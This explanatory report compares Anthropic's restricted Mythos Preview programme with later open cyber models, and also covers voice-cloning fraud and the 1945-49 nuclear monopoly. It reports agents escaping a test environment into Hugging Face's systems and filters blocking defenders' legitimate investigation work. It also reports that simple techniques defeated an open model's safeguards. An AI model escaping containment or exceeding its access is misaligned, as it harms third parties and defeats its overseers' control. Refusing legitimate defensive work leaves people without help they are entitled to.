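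Defenders outside the programme received a warning but no access to the model. On 28 April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that organisations had not yet fixed. A hospital, for example, could respond by installing updates faster, which requires no special access to AI.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many were in fields that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so partners were at most about one in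 a thousand of these.

### Thousands of flaws, 75 known fixes

After a month, most of the first partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000, 400 of them serious. The model also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

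Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put over five times as many fixes as usual into one release, and Microsoft expected its updates to keep growing. This suggests a lot of repair work, but it doesn't show what share of the known flaws remained.

The figures for open-source software are much more detailed. They cover flaws of high or critical severity up to 22 May:

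| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without checking, because the developers had asked for them straight away. Judging by the checked sample, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview estimated to be serious were real and serious. The 75 fixes would then cover about 2 per cent of the serious flaws it had found.

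People could not keep up with the model. Somebody had to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix already existed and write a report. The developers who received the reports were already dealing with a flood of poor ones written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also gave two less worrying reasons for the low count. Most of the reports were recent, and it had probably missed some unannounced fixes.

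The count would certainly have risen over the summer. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The last deadline for the 530 flaws reported by 22 May was 20 August, so if every developer met the deadline, all 530 fixes existed about a week before a comparable open model came out.

Flaws reported after 30 May could still be within their 90 days when the open model arrived. On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed flaws to report. Even if it had sent all of its first 530 reports since 7 April, reporting the rest at that pace would have taken until the end of July. Developers who took the full 90 days to fix the last of them would have finished in late October.

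Users also have to install each fix. The median organisation needs 43 days to do this on all its machines, so a fix published on 20 August would typically be in place by early October. Anthropic gave no figure for installation. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It could have let an attacker set up a convincing fake copy of a bank's website. The library's developers fixed it, but many of those devices are probably hard to update.

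Companies that repaired their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 75. But it suggests that having staff who can change the code may matter more than having the best model to search it.

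### Was Mythos Preview really better?

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that something about the data looked wrong. He objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests.

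Anthropic withholds details of flaws that attackers could still use, with good reason, but this also prevents outsiders from checking most of its results. Mozilla found many more flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview than with Claude Opus 4.6, which is better evidence that the model was an improvement. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks.

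Part of this disagreement may arise because finding flaws and building exploits are different skills. Several models and tools were good at finding flaws by spring 2026, but Mythos Preview stood out for building complete exploits from them. If so, organisations outside Glasswing lost less than they might have feared, because they could search their own code with ordinary models. The restriction mattered more for keeping Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits away from attackers.

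### Nineteen days without the best models

The American government interrupted the head start in June. Its 12 June order against foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It is unclear whether the first partners could still use the older Mythos Preview during this time.

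The order came ten days after Anthropic added its 150 new organisations, some of them outside the United States. If they lost access for the whole period, they lost more than a fifth of the time they had before a comparable open model appeared.

On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* points out that a company could download and adapt the model without depending on one supplier. For the next two weeks, a security team in Paris could run the best Chinese model on its own servers but could not use the best American ones.

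GLM-5.2 was less capable than Mythos Preview, and CAISI put its cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Some security researchers still thought it was dangerous. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes their concern that powerful hacking tools were becoming much cheaper and easier to get. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single difficult task holds most cyber criminals back, and that they could gain a lot from a private model that helps with many ordinary tasks, even if it can't write the most difficult exploits.

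If Saxe is right, the head start over ordinary criminals ended in June. That fits the evidence that attackers have mostly used AI to work faster. But GLM-5.2 failed every multi-stage attack in Irregular's tests, so its users would have had to guide it through most of an operation.

Lawfare, like Kapoor and Narayanan, would rather governments secure computer systems than restrict models. It advises governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

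### The release date of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security checks and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.ai on risk management, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

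Two weeks after the announcement is 28 August, though the true release date could be a few days earlier or later. This estimate agrees with AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which dates the launch to August, after a two-week delay, and with Blanco (2026), who wrote in *GLM-5.3* that the weights had been public for more than a month by 6 October.

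The length of the head start depends on when an organisation could begin and on which open model it was worried about:

| Starting point | Days until GLM-5.2 (16 June) | Days until GLM-5.3 (about 28 August) |
|---|---|---|
| First partners get Mythos Preview, 7 April | 70 | 143 |
| Anthropic adds 150 organisations, 2 June | 14 | 87 |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, 14 August | Already released | 14 |

The first partners had a head start of 143 days, or about 4.7 months, which is near the bottom of the 4 to 7 month lag that AISI measured for open models on cyber tasks. Anthropic had a little longer to search open-source software itself. By 22 May it had been using Mythos Preview on that code for "the last few months", so it must have started before the announcement.

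On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. An organisation that planned to finish its repairs by then would have been about three months too late for GLM-5.3. One company reaching this level in August doesn't contradict a forecast about many companies, but the forecast would have been misleading as a deadline because attackers need only one open model.

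Some attackers may not have had to wait for an open model. GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April and scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Anyone who could get round its safeguards had similar help for most of the head start. The Chinese security company 360 also said in June that its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

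### How close did GLM-5.3 come to Mythos?

Different testers came to different conclusions about how close GLM-5.3 was to the best closed models. This is partly because they compared it with different models and tested different skills:

| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
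| Z.ai | Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Z.ai | Attack tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |

In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent. This difference is too small to mean much. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a lead of about 3 percentage points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of about 6 for Mythos Preview. On this test, an open model roughly matched the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

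Z.ai's own results are less favorable to GLM-5.3. It was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Mythos 5 completed 181 attack tasks in two hours, more than GLM-5.3 completed in six. One reason is that Mythos 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, may be a stronger model. Anthropic had an interest in stressing the danger of a rival's open model, but Z.ai wanted to show that its model was good, so the companies' interests don't easily explain the difference.

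In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai achieved this by further training the same base model.

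Irregular's test is the most demanding because the model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 reached the final objective in three of 13 simulated attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Among closed models, Irregular first saw this kind of success with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That suggests a lag of about eight months on long attacks, compared with four to five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 on exploits. However, an attack counted as a success if the model completed it at least once, so a criminal who gets only one chance would do worse.

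GLM-5.3 may also be less impressive on unfamiliar software. In another of Irregular's tests, the model had to find flaws researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, although in some of them it only supported what the model had already worked out. Memorised code is just as useful for attacking popular open-source software, but it would not help much with a company's private code. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the comparison with them is not necessarily unfair.

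The two-week hold did little to make the published model safer. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious users could do, though they accepted that it could also help defenders. Irregular found that the model refused none of the tasks it was given.

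### Fixes that help attackers

A large repair effort can also help attackers, as Lee's October test for Epoch AI showed. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear in it before users get the update. GLM-5.3 turned some of these unshipped fixes into exploits for about $1,000 each. Attackers using this approach don't need to find flaws that Firefox's programmers missed.

The head start could not remove this problem, because every new fix creates another short period of danger. Shipping updates sooner shortens that period. If fixes appear in the public code at a steady rate and an update goes out every four weeks, a fix is visible for an average of two weeks before users can install it. Weekly updates would cut that to three or four days.

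The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview are much less of a concern. The fixes shipped in April, so people who installed the update were protected long before GLM-5.3 came out. But anyone still running the old version in September had a browser with hundreds of flaws. The fixes for those flaws were public, and anyone could now use a free model to read them.

This makes Glasswing's benefits uneven. Organisations that update automatically received the fixes with no effort. Those that update slowly may have been worse off for a while, because more fixes were being published than they could install. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in May and advised software companies to release fixes faster and to remind users more insistently to install them. It also recommended measures that don't depend on any single fix, such as a second login check and detailed records of network activity.

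### Were small defenders left out?

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to restricted access. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. It announced a programme, Open Source Shield, to check selected projects for flaws and give their developers access to its models. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

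A break-in at Hugging Face in July supports part of this argument. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when they escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. Defenders need to study malicious code and reconstruct attacks, and a filter can easily misclassify this work as hacking.

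American developers have tried to solve this by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI offers vetted defenders a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it updated in June to be more capable and less likely to refuse. Axios reports that the updated model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. These programmes help teams that apply in advance, but they are less useful to a small company that discovers an intruder and hasn't applied.

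Z.ai's approach differs mainly in how long the restriction lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic still vet the users of their strongest cyber models, but Z.ai published its model's weights after testing the model with selected partners for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, but it can enforce that only on its own servers.

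The Hugging Face case shows that defenders benefit from having a good open model. It is weaker evidence for releasing GLM-5.3, because the older GLM-5.2 was good enough for that investigation. Small teams could also search their code with ordinary closed models, as Claude Security's customers did, and fix what they found.

In May, volunteer developers already had more reports of flaws than they could handle, so access to a better model may not be their main problem. A second company searching the same projects will find more flaws, but this helps only if it also contributes fixes or pays people to review them. By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write fixes and to check new code before release. Anthropic was discussing how to get more open-source code reviewed and fixed, and it had begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers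 deal with reports.

### Did attacks increase?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Seven weeks later, there was little public sign of this. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

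No disaster followed immediately, which is reassuring, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence about the number of attacks. Criminals need time to build a new model into their tools, and spies try to stay hidden for months. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used, because much of what is known about misuse of Claude and ChatGPT comes from records that don't exist for private copies of GLM-5.3.

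Attackers were already using open-source AI before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. In the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An increase in such attacks during the autumn would therefore not necessarily be due to GLM-5.3. As of early December 2026, there is no good public measure of whether attacks became more common after the release.

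Even a reliable count of attacks would not show what the head start achieved. Attacks might have stayed level because Glasswing's partners had fixed the most dangerous flaws, or because most criminals were content with older methods. If attacks rose, they might have risen much more without the fixes. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April or kept it entirely to itself.

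Researchers could at least estimate how many flaws the head start removed. They could run GLM-5.3 on the April version of a program that Glasswing's partners had searched, then check which of the flaws it finds were fixed by 28 August. Suppose it finds 100 serious flaws, 60 of which were already fixed. Some of those fixes would have happened anyway, so the researchers would also need to repeat the test on a similar program that nobody had searched with Mythos Preview. If developers had fixed 15 of 100 serious flaws in that program, the head start would account for about 45 of the 60 fixes.

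It would be hard to find a fair comparison group for Anthropic's partners. Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important, and such companies usually already have better security teams. The organisations that joined in June might be a better comparison for those that joined in April, but only for the eight weeks between the two dates. Some companies outside the programme also benefited from the warning, because Glasswing led them to start searching their own code with public models, though they never had access to Mythos Preview.

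## What does the spread of voice cloning show about adapting in time?

More than a year before OpenAI publicly urged banks to stop accepting voices as passwords, anyone could copy a stranger's voice for about $5 a month. Some banks still accepted them in 2026. Most responses to voice cloning came after people had begun to misuse it, and a lack of time was not the main reason the slowest took so long.

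A voice-cloning system uses a recording of someone's voice to produce speech that sounds like that person reading a given text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company's system works. The model trains on recordings paired with transcripts, learning which sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text. It then needs only a 15-second sample to copy a new voice. It starts with random noise and gradually removes it until the result matches how that speaker would say the words. The developer doesn't retrain the model for each person, so copying another voice takes no more work than copying the first.

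### Withheld, sold and given away

An early warning about voice cloning came in November 2016, when Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program it never released. Given about 20 minutes of a person's recorded speech, VoCo could generate new words in their voice. Journalists immediately asked whether such software could defeat the voice checks that banks were beginning to introduce.

Three large companies later built much better systems and held them back. OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. In January 2023, Microsoft described VALL-E, which could clone a voice from a three-second sample, but did not publish the model. Meta did the same with Voicebox in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse.

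Their caution made little difference to criminals, because the start-up ElevenLabs opened its cloning service to the public in January 2023. Within about a week, people on the web forum 4chan were using it to make celebrities appear to read racist texts. In February, the journalist Joseph Cox uploaded five minutes of his own speech to the service and used the cloned voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

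OpenAI moved much more slowly. It began showing Voice Engine to senior policymakers in summer 2023, and used it that autumn to give ChatGPT a few preset voices based on paid actors. On 29 March 2024, it publicly said that the system could copy anyone's voice, but that only a small group of partners could use it for this. Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups were already selling the same ability by then. More than a year later, Voice Engine was still open only to a short list of partners, according to BGR.

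Open voice-cloning models arrived in between. In November 2023, Coqui released XTTS-v2, which copies a voice from a six-second clip. Its licence forbids commercial use, but that is unlikely to deter fraudsters. In May 2025, Resemble AI released Chatterbox, which needs a few seconds of speech. In a blind test that Resemble AI paid for, about 64 per cent of listeners preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs.

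| System anyone could use | Date | Months after OpenAI built Voice Engine | Compared with OpenAI's public preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs (closed) | January 2023 | 1 to 3 | 14 months earlier |
| XTTS-v2 (open) | November 2023 | About 12 | 4 months earlier |
| Chatterbox (open) | May 2025 | About 30 | 14 months later |

The lag between withheld and freely downloadable systems was therefore between 1 and 2.5 years, depending on whether XTTS-v2 was good enough to count as similar. Nobody has published a test of all these systems together, so a closer estimate isn't possible. Even the low end is much longer than the four to six months by which open models trail closed ones in general ability.

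Defenders got almost none of that time, because scammers only needed a service that would sell to them, and one was available within about three months of Voice Engine's development. If the time to adapt began with OpenAI's private briefings in summer 2023, defenders had none, because that service was already available. If it began with Adobe's demonstration, they had more than six years, and some banks spent part of that time signing customers up for voice identification.

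### The New Hampshire robocall

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got an automated call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary election. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls, and that a magician made the recording with ElevenLabs for $150.

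The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded within three weeks, ruling on 8 February that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act forbids most automated calls with such voices without the recipient's consent. Finance Alliance notes that the ruling let the FCC and state attorneys general take callers to court. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and the telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in 2025.

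The FCC could act this quickly because it only had to interpret a 33-year-old law. The ruling helps against mass calls that pass through an American telephone company. It does much less to stop a criminal abroad who calls one family and pretends to have kidnapped their daughter, since that person is already breaking more serious laws and is hard to find.

### What OpenAI asked society to do

In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI called for banks to phase out voice-based authentication and for governments to explore policies protecting people's voices. It also asked for public education about AI's abilities and faster work on tracing where recordings come from.

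The first request was the most specific, and banks have not carried it out. It wasn't new, either. Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* reports that in May 2023 the chairman of the Senate banking committee had asked six large American financial companies what they were doing about cloned voices. In February 2024, the bankers' trade paper, ABA Banking Journal (2024), wrote that voice had a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometric identifiers. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint for moving large sums. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, Scamicide's *Banks Are Wrong* (2026) criticized many banks for still offering voice verification and calling it secure.

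Banks defend voice checks in two ways. The Irish bank AIB tells customers in its *Voice ID FAQs* that nobody can write down or guess a voiceprint, unlike a password. That's true, but a scammer with a clip from social media doesn't have to guess. The better defence is that a voice is only one check among several. Wells Fargo told KQED that customers must combine it with another proof of identity. A strong second check stops a scammer who has only a cloned voice, so keeping the voice check does limited harm, but a date of birth adds very little protection. No official body seems to count how many banks use each arrangement.

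It is also unclear who could make the banks change. When a customer complained that the British bank Halifax had not offered them voice recognition, the Financial Ombudsman Service treated the choice of security system as mainly a matter for the bank's commercial judgement (*DRN 6253088*).

Governments have done more on the second request, but piecemeal. Tennessee passed a law protecting people's voices from AI copying eight days before OpenAI published its list. A Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that cloning someone's voice without permission violates their rights, according to PPC Land. In the US, a rule from the FTC, the consumer protection agency, has since 2024 made it easier to recover money from people who impersonate businesses or government agencies, but it doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson.

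The companies selling the technology could have prevented some of the misuse. OpenAI had said that any wide release should include a check that the speaker had knowingly agreed to have their voice copied, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. In March 2025, the American group Consumer Reports tested six cloning services. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical way to ensure the speaker had agreed. Testers could clone a voice from a public recording after, at most, ticking a box to say they had the right to. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made this harder.

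Progress in tracing recordings has mainly helped in cases where someone has a file to examine. OpenAI puts a watermark, a hidden signal that software can recognise, in everything Voice Engine produces. China has required AI services to label synthetic speech since September 2025. Resemble AI also built a watermark into Chatterbox, but the code is public, so a user can remove the step that adds it. These measures don't help much during a phone call. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection software works on finished recordings, and that checking every call live would be technically difficult and would raise privacy problems.

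### Can people hear the difference?

OpenAI's remaining request was for public education, and how much that helps depends on what people can learn. If listeners could recognise a clone with a little practice, a campaign that played sample recordings might be enough.

Barrington and colleagues tested 604 people with the voices of 220 Americans. They cloned each voice from only two short recordings, using ElevenLabs' instant service. In the first experiment, 304 participants heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, and the researchers didn't mention AI. In the second, 300 other participants heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated.

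| What participants heard | Result |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of the same person | Typical participant said "same person" 100% of the time |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | "Same person" 83% of the time |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | "Same person" 11% of the time |
| One real clip | 67% correctly called it real |
| One cloned clip | 61% correctly called it AI |

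Guessing would have given 50 per cent in the last two rows. People did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which is mildly encouraging because the average clip lasted about five seconds and a real scam call lasts longer. The participants also didn't know the speakers. A mother may know her daughter's voice far better, but she may also be terrified and listening over a bad line.

Listeners who score this low could not protect a bank. If its staff judged callers by ear as well as these participants did, and one caller in 750 was a clone, they would wrongly suspect about 400 genuine customers for every clone they caught.

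Another experiment found even less ability to tell the difference. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 British listeners. The listeners called the real voices human 62 per cent of the time and the clones 58 per cent. The researchers measured how well people separated the two with a standard formula:

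*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of real voices that listeners called human, *F* is the share of clones they called human, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means listeners can't tell clones from real voices, and a score of 1 would mean they had some real skill. The result was 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1. Lavan and colleagues repeated the test with 50 new listeners and got 0.13.

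The listeners were much better at spotting voices AI had invented from scratch, which they called human only 41 per cent of the time. Copying a real person apparently makes a voice more convincing as well as more dangerous. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and obvious faults from all the recordings, including the real ones, so listeners lacked some clues they might have in a live conversation.

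Practice may not help people much in recognising synthetic voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that after brief training, people's brains responded differently to real and synthetic voices, but their answers were no more accurate. The researchers hope that longer, more specialised training could help people use this difference to tell the voices apart.

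Official advice has been slow to catch up with these findings. In July 2026, the FBI told people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, though it acknowledged that a clone and the real person can sound nearly identical. A voice expert quoted in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) recommends a family safe word, which is a much stronger defence because it works however good the clone is. So does hanging up and calling the person back on a known number. Either takes a few minutes to arrange, yet the safe word was still being presented as new advice in October 2026.

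### How much fraud involves a cloned voice?

Nobody knows what the spread of voice cloning shows about adapting in time, and the official figures can't settle the question. The best source is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. It was the first edition to count AI-related complaints separately, so it can't show a trend in them.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Reported losses |
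|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million |
| Investment scams that mention AI | $632 million |
| Fake business emails and payment requests that mention AI | $30 million |
| "Distress" scams imitating a loved one | Just over $5 million |

The last row is the category closest to voice cloning, and it makes up less than 1 per cent of the AI total. Some of the other rows also include scams that used cloned voices, such as those of celebrities recommending an investment or a chief executive asking for a payment. The FBI does not say how much of the money these scams account for.

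The bureau marked a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, as PPC Land explains. A victim who never doubted the voice would probably not mention it. Other complaints may be wrongly marked as AI-related, because criminals were making fake calls from grandchildren in trouble long before AI, and a victim may now mistake an actor on a bad phone line for a voice clone. Still, even if the true losses from distress scams were 20 times the reported figure, they would be only about half of one per cent of the losses in the report.

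Other official figures are even less informative about AI. The FTC counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to all imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, but in its announcement it didn't separate losses involving AI from the rest. Some of that growth must have happened before cheap voice cloning was available.

The banking industry's figures are more alarming. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions grew about 20-fold in 2024, and that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly another 30 per cent in 2025. But a 20-fold rise from a very small number can still leave a small number of attacks. Together, the sources are evidence that fraudsters increasingly use cloned voices, but not that cloning has caused a large share of the rise in fraud so far.

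### Images and video took another route

With images, the public had free tools almost from the start. Software for putting one person's face on another's body spread on Reddit in late 2017, and people used it mostly to make pornography of women without their consent. The lag was also short when better image generators appeared. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with restricted access, and the open model Stable Diffusion followed in August.

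Lawmakers concentrated on getting harmful images taken down. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That requirement took effect more than eight years after the first face-swapping tools appeared, too late for many victims.

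The same approach can't work for most voice fraud because a phone call, unlike an image on a website, leaves nothing for the victim to find or a company to delete. The money may also be gone before the victim suspects anything. Live video fraud has the same problem. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference with what seemed to be the company's finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. A rule requiring someone to confirm large payments through a separate channel would have been more useful in that case than any law on removing content.

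### Would more time have helped?

Almost nothing designed for cloned voices was ready when the public got access in January 2023:

| Response | Date | Compared with public access |
|---|---|---|
| Law on artificial voices in automated calls | 1991 | Long before, for other reasons |
| Senate questions to banks | May 2023 | 4 months after |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | 13 months after, and after the Biden robocall |
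| OpenAI's public request to banks | March 2024 | 14 months after |
| First FBI count of AI-related fraud | Covers 2025 | At least 2 years after |
| Consent checks at all major cloning services | Not by March 2025 | More than 2 years late |
| End of voice checks at banks | Not by early 2026 | More than 3 years late |

The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls in November 2023, two months before the robocall. If the lag had been somewhat longer and ElevenLabs had launched a year later, the FCC's ruling might well have come first. It might not have stopped Kramer, who took the risk of breaking election law anyway.

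More time would probably not have changed what the banks did. Three years passed between Cox's experiment and Scamicide's complaint, about five times the longest lag AISI measured for open models in cyber security in July 2026. Banks had a public demonstration, questions from a senator and a warning from the company that built one of the best systems, but they had no deadline. Voice checks are convenient for customers, and if losses from cloned voices really are small, a bank may reasonably decide that replacing the checks isn't urgent.

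Britain set a deadline of October 2024, and since then its banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom criminals trick into sending money. The rule applies whether the criminal cloned a voice or imitated it unaided, though it wasn't written for AI. It also gives banks a financial reason to stop suspicious payments.

It is in some ways easy to be complacent about voice cloning, because most of the harm falls on one family or company at a time. A government facing a new biological weapon would have much stronger reasons to hurry. Plans that rely on developers holding back are also hard to apply to voice cloning. OpenAI described Voice Engine as a small model, and a start-up could build and sell something similar within months. The companies with the strongest AI models in 2026 had far fewer rivals that could release something comparable, so Anthropic's restriction of Mythos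 Preview gave defenders more time.

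## Did the United States waste its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949?

The United States partly wasted its monopoly. It probably could not have used the monopoly to prevent an arms race, but it did little to prepare for a world with two nuclear powers. The monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. That is about ten times as long as the lag between closed and open AI models, and American leaders knew from the start that it would end. In April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Harry Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that the country almost certainly could not stay ahead indefinitely.

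### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin found that estimates of how long the monopoly would last ranged from two years to forever. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, gave three different ranges in the autumn of 1945 alone, the longest being 15 to 20 years.

The table counts each forecast from the date the forecaster made it. Bush and Conant's forecast comes from the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, and Langmuir's from Time's *World War III Preview*.

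| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | September 1944 | 1947 to 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | 1946 | 1949 | None |
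| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| CIA | August 1949 | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as it did more work. In 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and called mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The CIA repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test. Its analysts gave that date again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, as Burr (2009) notes in his collection of declassified documents.

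Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had quietly bought 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought building a nuclear industry would be much harder than working out the physics. Industrialists who had built his plants agreed. One told officials that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to copy a single plant that made bomb material, according to War on the Rocks.

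Groves was right that uranium was a bottleneck, but there was more of it than he thought, because hardly anyone had looked for it before the war. The CIA had evidence of this. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Uranium producers use such calcium to extract the metal from its ore, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the CIA's analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for such a large programme.

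Forecasters also rarely said whether "five years" meant five years until a working reactor, a first test or a useful stockpile. Gordin found that people who said five years in 1945 often still said it in 1947 and 1949.

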